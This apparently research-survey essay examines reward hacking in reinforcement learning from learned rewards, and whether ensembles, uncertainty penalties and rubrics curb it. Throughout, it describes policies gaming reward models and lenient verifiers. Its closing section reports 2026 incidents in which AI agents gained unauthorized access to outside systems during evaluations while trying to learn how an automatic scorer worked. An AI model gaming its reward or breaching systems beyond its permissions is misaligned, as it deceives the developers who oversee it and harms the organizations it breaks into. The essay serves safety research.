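The proof limits the gain in reward first by divergence and then by data. A policy that starts with no preference for better responses and moves K nats can't raise its average reward by more than σ√(2K), because reaching rarer and better responses requires more divergence. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about any other responses, so their expected quality is only average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of m draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

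Neither part depends on the method used to fit the reward model, so the limit applies equally to a single network, an ensemble and any conservative reward. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a reward model that come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. Noisy labels don't change the form of the law.

The limit rises very slowly with more data. If 1% of responses are relevant to a given prompt, 100,000 comparisons support a move of about 7.6 nats and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. Increasing the number of comparisons to a million adds about 2.3 nats and raises the maximum gain by only 14%.

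The limit stays flat past the distance that the data can support, so a decline in the gold reward means that the policy is making poor use of the comparisons. An ideal conservative reward would turn the decline into a plateau. It could also extend training if the plain reward model's peak lay well below the limit. But in this model, a method that has reached the limit can go further only with more comparisons.

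In the opening example, the peak moved from 4 nats to 16 and doubled in height, in proportion to √K. If the plain reward model had already reached the limit at 4 nats, moving the peak to 16 would require about 160,000 times as many comparisons. If it had left most of the information in its data unused, a conservative reward might move the peak that far without new data. How much further training can run on the same data therefore depends on how much information ordinary reward models leave unused, and Aouad and colleagues didn't test a conservative reward that could help show this.

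The researchers tested how the best gold reward grows with M, the number of comparisons, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, the researchers found the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 responses on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. The slow growth is well supported in this setup, but the square root is less certain. The experiments involved no human labels or policy training.

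The most important assumption is that rewards are independent, so that learning about one response reveals nothing about another. Real reward models generalize. If people consistently prefer answers that cite evidence, a network can apply this preference to answers nobody has compared. The experiment relied on generalization because none of the evaluated prompts appeared in the training comparisons. The theory represents generalization only through p, the overlap between prompts. The good fit therefore supports the predicted curve more than the theory's explanation for it.

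Yu and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. In their simplified setting, the true reward depends on a few features that the reward model already judges perfectly, and all its errors come from irrelevant features. They prove that a suitable penalty then keeps up with the best possible choice as the number of samples grows, and that the gain never reaches a limit set by the data. Real reward models presumably fall between these two cases. They can learn general patterns from a modest number of comparisons, and they bring knowledge from pretraining that Aouad and colleagues leave out, but both have limits. The closer reality is to independent rewards, the less a conservative reward can extend training without new labels.

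### Measuring the two effects separately

An experiment could test whether a conservative reward prevents reward hacking or lets training run further before it begins. Researchers would train two policies from the same starting model with the same ensemble, one on the ensemble's mean and the other on the mean minus an uncertainty penalty, so that the benefit of averaging would not be mistaken for a benefit of the penalty. They would save checkpoints at closely spaced KL divergences and score them with a gold model or human raters not used to train either policy.

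Prevention is the conservative policy's gold reward minus the plain policy's, measured at the divergence where the plain policy's gold reward peaks. Extension is how much the conservative policy's gold reward rises from that divergence to its own peak. Prevention and extension add up to the difference in gold reward between the two policies' best checkpoints. In the opening example, each would be 0.5.

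The conservative run has to continue without a KL penalty until its gold reward falls or clearly levels off. With a KL penalty, a flat curve could simply mean that the policy has stopped moving. The runs should be compared at equal divergence because a penalty can also slow the policy down, so the two policies may have diverged by different amounts after the same number of steps. Researchers should also report the number of steps, since developers pay for each one.

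For PPO, Coste and colleagues estimated the divergence by averaging half the square of the log probability ratio, which varies less between samples than the log ratio itself. The estimate is reasonable near the starting point, where a log ratio of 2 gives 2, but it exaggerates large divergences, so that a log ratio of 10 gives 50. The additional training that a conservative reward allows takes place at these large divergences.

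Picking the highest point of a noisy curve also makes the peak look better than it is. Researchers can correct for this by locating each peak on one set of prompts and measuring its height on another, over several training runs. They should also score the plain policy at the point where a realistic stopping rule would have ended its training, because a developer without a gold model would rarely stop exactly at the peak.

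People should then read samples from three checkpoints and count the exploits: the plain policy at its peak, the conservative policy at the same divergence, and the conservative policy at its own peak. If the counts were proportional to the reward lost to the downward bend in the opening example, the penalty would halve exploitation if the developer stopped at the plain policy's peak, and double it if they continued to the conservative policy's peak.

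## Which kinds of reward hacking these methods leave in place

An uncertainty penalty works only where reward models disagree. In the earlier worked example, response C got past every rule because all five models overrated it equally. How much reward hacking remains therefore depends on how many errors the ensemble members share. Eisenstein and colleagues studied this with human preference data.

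### How much related reward models share

The researchers used three tasks. For Reddit posts and assistant dialogues, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For news articles, they learned to judge whether the article supports the summary. The reward models had 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. For each task and size, the researchers used 25 reward models from five pretraining runs, so they could measure how much of one model's error also appears in related models.

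One reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and other reward models scored its picks. At the largest model size, the first model scored its picks 2.21 points above an ordinary sample. Models that shared its pretraining run scored them 1.96 points above, and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 points above. Using only models with shared pretraining would therefore miss more than half of the exaggeration that the less related models revealed, and larger models did not eliminate this gap. Even 1.68 may be too high, because the less related models were trained on the same comparisons as the first.

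To compare ensembles, Eisenstein and colleagues trained an evaluator reward model larger than those in the ensembles. The table shows how often the evaluator scored the response chosen using the 3-billion-parameter reward models higher than a single sample from the starting policy.

| Reward used to choose | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant dialogues, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
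| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining helped, but both conservative rules did slightly worse than the plain mean, except on summarization with the smallest models, where subtracting the standard deviation had a small advantage (73.1% against 72.1%). Best-of-64 moves the policy only about 3 nats, and disagreement between reward models may not indicate much about quality after so little optimization.

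In reinforcement learning on the dialogues, policies trained against one of the smallest reward models did best with a KL weight of 0.1, scoring 1.43 on the evaluator. Their score fell to 1.03 at a weight of 0.05 and to −0.35 at 0.025. Policies trained against the mean of five such models, each pretrained with a different seed, did best at a weight of 0.05, scoring 1.75, and fell to 1.22 at 0.025. The ensemble therefore raised the best score and reached it with a weaker penalty, which suggests that it extended useful training as well as preventing some hacking. With the two larger sizes of reward model, the scores of policies trained against pretraining ensembles kept improving as the penalty weakened, over the whole range of weights.

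The evaluator had learned from the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also had PaLM-2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, judge the policies trained with the largest reward models. PaLM-2 still favored the ensembles, but its judgments showed more reward hacking than the evaluator's, and win rates fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can therefore miss such a decline.

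### Five hacks that survived

The researchers then searched the outputs for behaviors that appeared in neither the starting policy nor the human comparisons. They found five and tracked each one throughout training.

On the dialogues, policies learned to answer in lists. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the comparison data, but roughly 50% of the policies' responses after training against the ensemble. The raters' choices show no visible preference for lists, so the reward models' bias toward them must have a less direct source.

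On the Reddit posts, both the length of the summaries and the longest sequence they shared with the original post doubled. Here the data does contain a hint of both changes, because raters preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying. Training then increased both far beyond anything the raters had seen.

With every reward model, the news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. A summary that makes few specific claims is unlikely to contradict its source, so a reward for factual support encourages vagueness. Ensembles improved the results on this task only a little.

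These hacks were tracked using the ensemble's mean, so the results don't show how a conservative rule would have handled each one. Taking the minimum score might have reduced the lists, because only three of the five members led to about 50% lists when policies were trained against them individually, and the other two may have scored lists lower. The minimum would probably have helped less with length, because training against any of the members made summaries much longer.

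These findings are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, whose experiment left out one source of shared error, the biases of human raters. The same gold model labeled their data and defined quality, so reproducing such a bias could not count as a mistake.

### Why agreement persists far from the data

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds tend to disagree when two responses score almost equally, because a small change in the fit reverses their ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near these decision boundaries but underestimate it far from the training data. Training moves the policy away from the boundaries, toward responses that every model scores too highly because of the same error.

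Suppose five reward models have all learned to add about one point for every ten extra words, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between them. A summary 100 words longer than usual then gains an average of 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1. The unearned reward and the disagreement both grow in proportion to the padding, so subtracting one standard deviation from the mean still leaves a gain of 9 points, and more padding would increase it further.

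The variance grows with the square of the length, so a variance penalty eventually stops this. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty subtracts only half a point from the 10, and the penalized reward keeps rising until the summary is 1,000 words too long. Real reward models aren't this linear, but they can extrapolate a shared trend in the same way.

Changing the pretraining seed only partly solves the problem, because all five pretrained models were trained on samples of one web corpus and then on the same human comparisons. In an earlier experiment that Eisenstein and colleagues discuss, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their human comparisons but started both from the same pretraining. An ensemble that varied the corpus, the raters and their instructions would have fewer mistakes in common, but it would cost much more.

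Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that measure how far a response lies from the preference data. Yu and colleagues' penalty on unusual-looking responses does roughly this. Such a method can flag a summary twice the normal length even when every reward model scores it highly. But it can't detect errors in text that resembles the preference data, such as a false claim in an ordinary-looking answer.

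### How good the estimates are now

*RewardUQ* compares how well current methods detect their own errors on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. They started from either general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or versions with up to 8 billion parameters that another group had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs.

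The choice of starting model and its size both mattered more than the method. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and the researchers think many of those studies would have done better with a model already tuned for judging preferences.

The ensemble of heads gave badly calibrated bounds on its predictions when it started from a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters, possibly because of overfitting. The LoRA ensemble and the dropout method needed so much compute that the researchers tested them only up to 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how they behave at the sizes large developers use.

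Larger reward models were more accurate, but the overall scores improved less and less with size. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. An uncertainty penalty depends on the reward model being uncertain when it is wrong, so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make the penalty work better.

Their ranking formula also suits this purpose imperfectly. If T is the number of pairs a model judges correctly and F the number it judges wrongly, the formula is

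confident and right / (T + 0.2F) − confident and wrong / (F + 0.2T).

Two hypothetical models each get 800 of 1,000 pairs right. The first is confident about every answer and scores 0.952 − 0.556 = 0.40. The second is confident about 400 of its correct answers and only 40 of its mistakes, and scores 0.476 − 0.111 = 0.37. The formula ranks the first model higher, even though the second is uncertain about 80% of its errors and a penalty based on the first model's uncertainty would do nothing. The researchers acknowledge that the formula involves trade-offs, and they separately required reasonable calibration when choosing settings.

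### Rare errors without limit

Another limit concerns how large the errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. What a KL penalty can guarantee depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0, and light-tailed if it shrinks at least as fast as some such exponential.

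If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can get arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Such a policy almost always behaves normally but very occasionally gives a response whose reward the proxy enormously overestimates.

For example, suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a response that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 1 point to the average reward but only 0.006 nats to the KL divergence from the starting policy. If an error of a million points has a chance of one in a trillion, raising it to one in a million adds another point and only about 0.00001 nats. With a light tail, such small divergences can't raise the reward this much. If the 1,000-point error had a chance of e^(−1000), raising it to one in a thousand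 would add about 1 nat.

The KL penalty then barely restrains the policy, and true quality can stay at its starting level while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove a similar result for selecting responses whose reward exceeds a high threshold, so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence.

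The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, and that the catastrophic outcome is more likely when developers cap the divergence. A policy at the cap can still make its rare hacks more extreme by giving up some quality in its ordinary responses.

Heavy-tailed errors would also weaken the rules for combining an ensemble. Suppose five models make independent errors, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of overrating a response by 1,000 points. The chance that all five overrate the same response is 10^(−30). Raising the probability of such responses to one in a thousand would add about 0.06 nats of KL divergence, which is ten times as much as with one model but still very little. In practice, taking the lowest of the five scores would protect better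 than this calculation suggests, because training can reinforce only responses that the policy samples, and it would never sample one that rare.

A variance penalty can limit the error more effectively if the models' disagreement grows with it. If their standard deviation is always at least half the error x, a penalty weight of 0.5 subtracts at least x²/8, so the error can never add more than 2 points to the penalized reward. Subtracting one standard deviation instead might remove only half the error and leave the tail as heavy as before. None of these rules reduces an error that all the models share equally. A bounded reward such as PAR rules out the catastrophic case, because no single response can earn an enormous score.

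Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve, but its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings that it would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by about 0.02 points.

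Light-tailed errors guarantee a good outcome only if they are also independent of true quality. If quality also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality indefinitely. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall instead, so at least one of these conditions must have failed in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. For example, the two could be linked if a reward model favors length, because padding a summary raises its score and makes it worse.

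### Counting hacks in a gridworld

Most of the papers on conservative rewards measure quality, but *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) counts hacking incidents directly. Its main experiment uses an agent on a 10-by-10 grid, not a language model. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step. Three trap squares give 4 points each, although the true objective penalizes visiting them.

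The agent keeps five estimates of each action's long-term value and also receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. With the paper's settings, it ranks actions by

average value / (1 + m + h),

where m is the standard deviation of the five estimates and h is that of the ratings. In the last 100 training episodes, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times and the uncertainty-aware agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Three methods that are cautious in other ways, for instance by limiting how much the policy can change in one update, didn't reduce the visits.

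The paper builds much of this success into the test. One simulated annotator gives ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement partly reveals where the traps are. The theory likewise assumes that large errors come with high uncertainty, which rules out shared errors. The paper also reports that, on a smaller grid, trap visits fell from 16.2 to 4 when the method used the value estimates without the annotators' disagreement, and to about zero when it used both. The fall to 4 is more informative because nobody built a signal into the value estimates.

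Avoiding traps also didn't make the agent good at its task. On the large grid it earned 1.2 points per episode, whereas walking straight to the goal would earn about 8. On the small grid its true return was −4.0, which is what an agent gets by wandering for all 40 steps. But the paper reports an observed return of 9.1 for the same agent, which would fit a direct walk to the goal, so at least one of these figures is hard to interpret. The trap counts are also inconsistent, because another table gives 141 and 10 visits for what appears to be the same comparison on the large grid, although the percentage reduction is similar.

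The formula would also need changing before anyone used it on language models. Dividing by the uncertainty lowers positive values but raises negative ones, so an action's value of −4 becomes −2 if m + h is 1. Reward models trained to center their scores on zero give many responses negative scores, and uncertainty would raise those scores.

### Whether the remaining hacks are harder to notice

If ensembles remove random errors but leave shared ones, they may remove the hacks that people would have noticed anyway. The reward models in an ensemble will probably give different scores to bizarre text, which readers would probably spot themselves. A polished answer that contains a false claim will probably get similar scores from all the models, because the raters who supplied the comparisons may have believed the claim.

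The survey by Wang and colleagues gives a reason to expect such blind spots. A reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so it can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the human comparisons never distinguished the two, adding more models trained on those comparisons won't help. The survey ranks exploits, starting with surface features such as length and flattery, which are usually the easiest to see, then fabricated reasoning, and finally manipulating the evaluator and tampering with tests or logs.

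The hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found don't fit this prediction well. Policies trained with their ensembles still exploited lists, long summaries and copied text, all of which a short program can count. But the researchers found these hacks by looking for them, so their sample contains only hacks that people can notice, and we can't tell from it how many subtler ones the same policies had learned.

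Shared errors seem to be of two kinds. Some come from extending a real preference too far, such as a preference for slightly longer summaries. The resulting responses look unusual compared with the training data, so developers can find and correct these errors. Others come from mistakes in the raters' judgment and can occur in ordinary text, where both ensembles and checks for unusual responses miss them. The argument that the remaining hacks are harder to notice is strongest for this second kind.

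Longer training could make these errors worse. In the earlier best-of-n example, a conservative reward halves β from 0.25 to 0.125. Suppose it does so by removing random errors and leaving the shared ones. If the developer stops at the old peak, shared errors reduce the gold reward by 0.5 points, as they did before. At the new peak they reduce it by 2.0 points, four times as much, although the gold reward has only doubled. This split is hypothetical, and real errors may not add so simply. The gold reward also has to come from an evaluator that doesn't share the errors, or the measured reward won't reflect the 2.0-point reduction.

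This weakens the case for conservative rewards as a safety measure more than the case for using them to extend reinforcement learning. The developer gets better answers on average at the new peak, but a larger share of the remaining faults may be ones that neither the ensemble nor a reviewer catches. If the policy had failed conspicuously, the developer would at least have known to stop. But reviewers who no longer have to deal with padding and nonsense have more time to check facts, so they might catch more of the subtle errors.

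None of these studies tested the whole prediction. Eisenstein and colleagues came closest. They tracked specific hacks through training and found a larger decline when they used an outside judge than when they used an evaluator trained on the same data. Although the ensemble policies' rewards held up better, they didn't train those policies longer than the others, and they didn't measure how often people overlooked each hack.

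Researchers could plant known errors in the reward models by altering some of the preference comparisons so that responses with either of two flaws win more often than they should. One flaw would be easy to see, such as a needless list, and the other hard to see, such as an invented but plausible citation. Every member of the ensemble would train on the altered data, so they would all share both errors. The researchers would check that the reward models overrate the two flaws by similar amounts. Otherwise, the policy might use one flaw more often only because it earns a larger reward.

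Researchers would then train one policy on a single reward model and another on the ensemble with an uncertainty penalty, stopping each when its scores from an evaluator trained on unaltered data declined. Reviewers who didn't know about the planted flaws would spend a fixed amount of time inspecting each response. The responses would come from the same three checkpoints as in the experiment proposed earlier, one from the single-model policy and two from the ensemble policy.

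If the number of flawed responses per thousand that get past the reviewers stays level or falls from the conservative policy's first checkpoint to its second, the extra training hasn't made hidden errors more common. If that number and the evaluator's score both rise, the developer is accepting more undetected errors in exchange for better average quality. Repeating the experiment with a few ensemble members trained on unaltered comparisons would show how much independent data is needed before the penalty applies to the invented citations.

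## Whether errors in learned rewards limit today's largest training runs

A conservative reward can extend a training run only if errors in the reward would otherwise have ended it. Such errors usually did end the runs in the controlled experiments, because researchers optimized small policies against learned reward models until quality fell. Developers of the largest models can instead have a program compute the reward, or stop using a learned reward before it does much damage. Their runs may also reach a limit unrelated to the reward.

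### DeepSeek's 400 steps

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first trained a related model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. Over 10,400 steps of GRPO, R1-Zero received reward for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked both. It compared final answers to math problems with the known ones and ran code against test cases.

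The KL penalty was tiny, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero near its starting point. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Moving far from the starting model apparently does little harm if the reward is right.

The team did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models during training would also have taken a lot of compute and complicated the pipeline.

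R1 also had to write well and answer open questions, which no program can grade. For these tasks, Guo and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek's own V3 model judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, and they kept only pairs with a clear winner. They also kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long answers. They trained a second reward model, for safety, on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe.

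Despite these precautions, they used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because they found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. In one example run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contest problems from Codeforces.

DeepSeek had compute to spare and quality still to gain, but it stopped early because it didn't trust the reward, which supports the scaling view. The training phase of R1, which came after R1-Zero, took about 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes. Over the whole final stage, R1's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its score on Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. (Language models judge both benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that the judges share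 with the reward model.) Guo and colleagues write that for tasks without a reliable reward, scaling up reinforcement learning "remains an open challenge", and they hope for a more robust reward model.

The Codeforces run is weaker evidence of reward model errors than it first appears, because a helpfulness reward model doesn't grade contest programming. Some of the decline could come from the policy losing programming skill while it practices helpfulness, which could happen even with a perfect helpfulness reward. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to biases in the reward model, but a lower Codeforces score could result from either cause, and an uncertainty penalty would address only the biases.

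### What changes when a program computes the reward

R1-Zero's rewards are verifiable, meaning they come from a check such as an answer key or a unit test. Such a check can still be wrong, as the exploits in Anthropic's coding environments showed, but it has no ensemble members whose disagreement could reveal the error, so developers have to find and fix the flaw.

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A program computed the rewards in all of the book's experiments, so the run had no learned reward model, although the pattern looks just like overoptimization of one. When reward and evaluation diverge, Verma recommends first checking each component of the reward and then auditing the policy's behavior. If the policy is exploiting a reward with several components, he recommends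 making the reward depend on a correct answer.

The experiments ran on one or a few GPUs, so they can't establish what limits the largest runs. They do show that a rising reward and falling accuracy aren't enough to identify a learned reward model as the cause. Verma also warns about evaluation. The ranking in one of his comparisons changed when he expanded it from 36 test questions to 500.

Many rewards fall between a program and a preference model. When the DeepSeek team selected reasoning examples for fine-tuning, they had V3 judge some answers by comparing them with a reference answer. The judge is still a neural network, but its task is much easier than deciding which of two essays is better. For tasks with no single reference answer, developers increasingly use rubrics.

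### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. A language model, called the verifier, checks which criteria the response meets, and the policy receives reward accordingly. This makes an open-ended task look more like a verifiable one, but the verifier can misjudge whether the response meets a criterion, and the rubric can omit something important.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale, measured both problems on medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained policies against one verifier and evaluated them with three leading language models from different families as judges. When the training verifier was weak, the policies' rewards rose a lot, but the gains did not carry over to the judges' scores. The policies exploited the verifier more as training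 went on.

Much of the exploitation came from a few recurring mistakes. Verifiers accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, treated implied content as stated, or gave credit for text on roughly the right topic. For example, if a criterion asks for a drug and its maximum dose, a lenient verifier might accept an answer that names only the drug. Stronger verifiers greatly reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it.

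Even strong verifiers couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. When they applied it, they preferred the trained policy to the model it started from, but judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. Training had made the responses more complete and more likely to mention the points in the rubric, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Combining several verifiers should therefore help with lenient grading but not with missing criteria. Suppose a response fully meets six of ten criteria and half-meets the other four. A lenient verifier gives it 1.0, and two stricter ones give it 0.6. Taking the minimum score removes the undeserved credit. If the response also contained three false statements and no criterion covered factual accuracy, all three verifiers would give the same scores as before, and no rule for combining them would lower the reward. The verifiers share this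 error, so someone has to add the missing criterion to the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues also introduce a diagnostic that uses the policy's own log probabilities and needs no verifier. It detected when a policy trained with a weak verifier had stopped improving. A developer could use such a signal to decide when to end training, which would prevent some exploitation but would not extend the run.

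The three judges are also language models, so they may share blind spots with each other and the training verifier. But shared blind spots would probably make the study underestimate exploitation. Together, the study and DeepSeek's experience support the claim that errors in learned rewards limit training on open-ended tasks.

### Limits that remain when the reward is right

If errors in the reward were the main limit on reinforcement learning, training on problems with reliable answers should keep paying off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested how far it does. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems, and measured the share of held-out problems it solved. Their results fit the curve

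R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the initial pass rate and A the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

With B = 2, close to some of the fitted values, a run has made 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. The pass rate levels off but never falls, unlike the gold reward in the 2022 experiment.

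The ceiling depends on the training recipe. The researchers wrote in their conference slides, "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" Suppose two recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have ceilings of 0.52 and 0.61. With B = 2, the better recipe passes 0.52 at about 1.6 times its C_mid, while the other can't exceed 0.52 with any amount of compute.

Those two ceilings come from an actual comparison in which only numerical precision differed. Using 32-bit numbers in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with no change to the reward. Precision matters because the software that generates responses and the software that updates the policy calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small mismatches can distort it. The table lists the precision change and others that Khatri and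 colleagues tested.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers in the final layer | 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Newer loss functions (CISPO, GSPO) | Much higher | CISPO is also faster |
| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger model | Much higher | Passes the small model with a sixth of its compute |
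| Generating responses while the policy updates | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalizing advantages | About the same | About the same |

These effects aren't additive. In the final recipe, ScaleRL, undoing one choice at a time usually left the ceiling about the same, and the 32-bit fix made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. Repeated runs also differed by about 0.02, so small differences between the effects in the table may be noise.

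The experiments suggest that the supply of useful problems also limits training. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem, and if they all earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues excluded such groups from each update and permanently removed problems once the policy solved them in at least 90% of attempts. As a policy improves, more of its problems become too easy, while others may remain too hard for it ever to solve.

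They also found that with small batches, the policy kept improving on held-out problems of the same kind while its scores on other benchmarks leveled off. A developer watching only those benchmarks might blame reward hacking, even though the reward was correct.

Most runs may never get close to their performance ceiling. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance typically plateaus only at far more compute than is available for most reinforcement learning. Several groups have therefore fitted a simpler law, in which performance rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. In the paper's tests, both this law and the one with a ceiling fit the observed data almost perfectly and predicted math performance well at up to twice the compute. Predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. If the simpler law holds over the range of compute that developers can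 afford, they usually stop a run because of its cost.

### The price of further gains

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much compute reinforcement learning needs to improve a model, using charts that OpenAI had published about its reasoning models. Letting a model use 100 times as much compute when it answers raises its AIME score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raises it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take about 10,000 times as much. A later chart for o1 and o3 shows a similar slope, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

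Ord's figures imply a gain of roughly 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training. At that rate, tripling the length of training, as Bukharin and colleagues did with more robust reward models, would add about 7 or 8 points. The comparison is loose because Ord's figures are for math with known answers, and nobody has shown that learned rewards produce gains at the same rate.

Ord also estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute it would take to match the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He assumes that each such step needed about 100 times as much pretraining compute, and cites earlier estimates that using about 1,000 times as much compute to answer gives a similar gain. He arrives at a million times as much compute for reinforcement learning, because it needs twice as many factors of ten as answering does.

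Early gains from scaling reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers had been using so little for it. R1-Zero's training, for example, took 3.75% as much compute as pretraining its base model, according to Khatri and colleagues. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. If the two use the same amount, increasing it tenfold makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought that leading companies were close to using equal amounts, and that they might get another jump or two before further scaling required large increases in total compute.

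His estimate relies on a few charts from one company, mostly for one benchmark. Training recipes can also be improved, as ScaleRL showed, and companies still consider large runs worthwhile. But if he is roughly right, a conservative reward that made ten times as much training worthwhile would be of limited use to a developer who could barely afford the current run.

The economics of longer training are better for open-ended tasks. DeepSeek used so little compute on preference training that even a tenfold increase, from 400 steps to 4,000, would have required far less than pretraining. Reinforcement learning with learned rewards may still be on the part of Ord's curve where gains take little compute, because reward hacking kept developers from training longer.

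### Training paused in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their reinforcement learning after their models broke into other organizations' computer systems. This suggests another way reward errors could limit training. If flawed rewards teach models to misbehave, and companies stop training as a result, a method that prevents reward hacking would also save training time.

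In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it afterwards paused certain frontier training for two weeks to better isolate its training systems, monitor them more closely and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the largest on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place. In an August post, OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

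Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during outside evaluations, and another incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments still awaited manual review.

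Both companies said they paused training because agents had taken unauthorized actions, which is a different problem from a reward model overrating bad responses. They resumed after improving security and monitoring, and neither said it had needed a better reward model first. The incidents also happened during evaluations, when no reward was updating the models.

METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the about 700 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented such a check.

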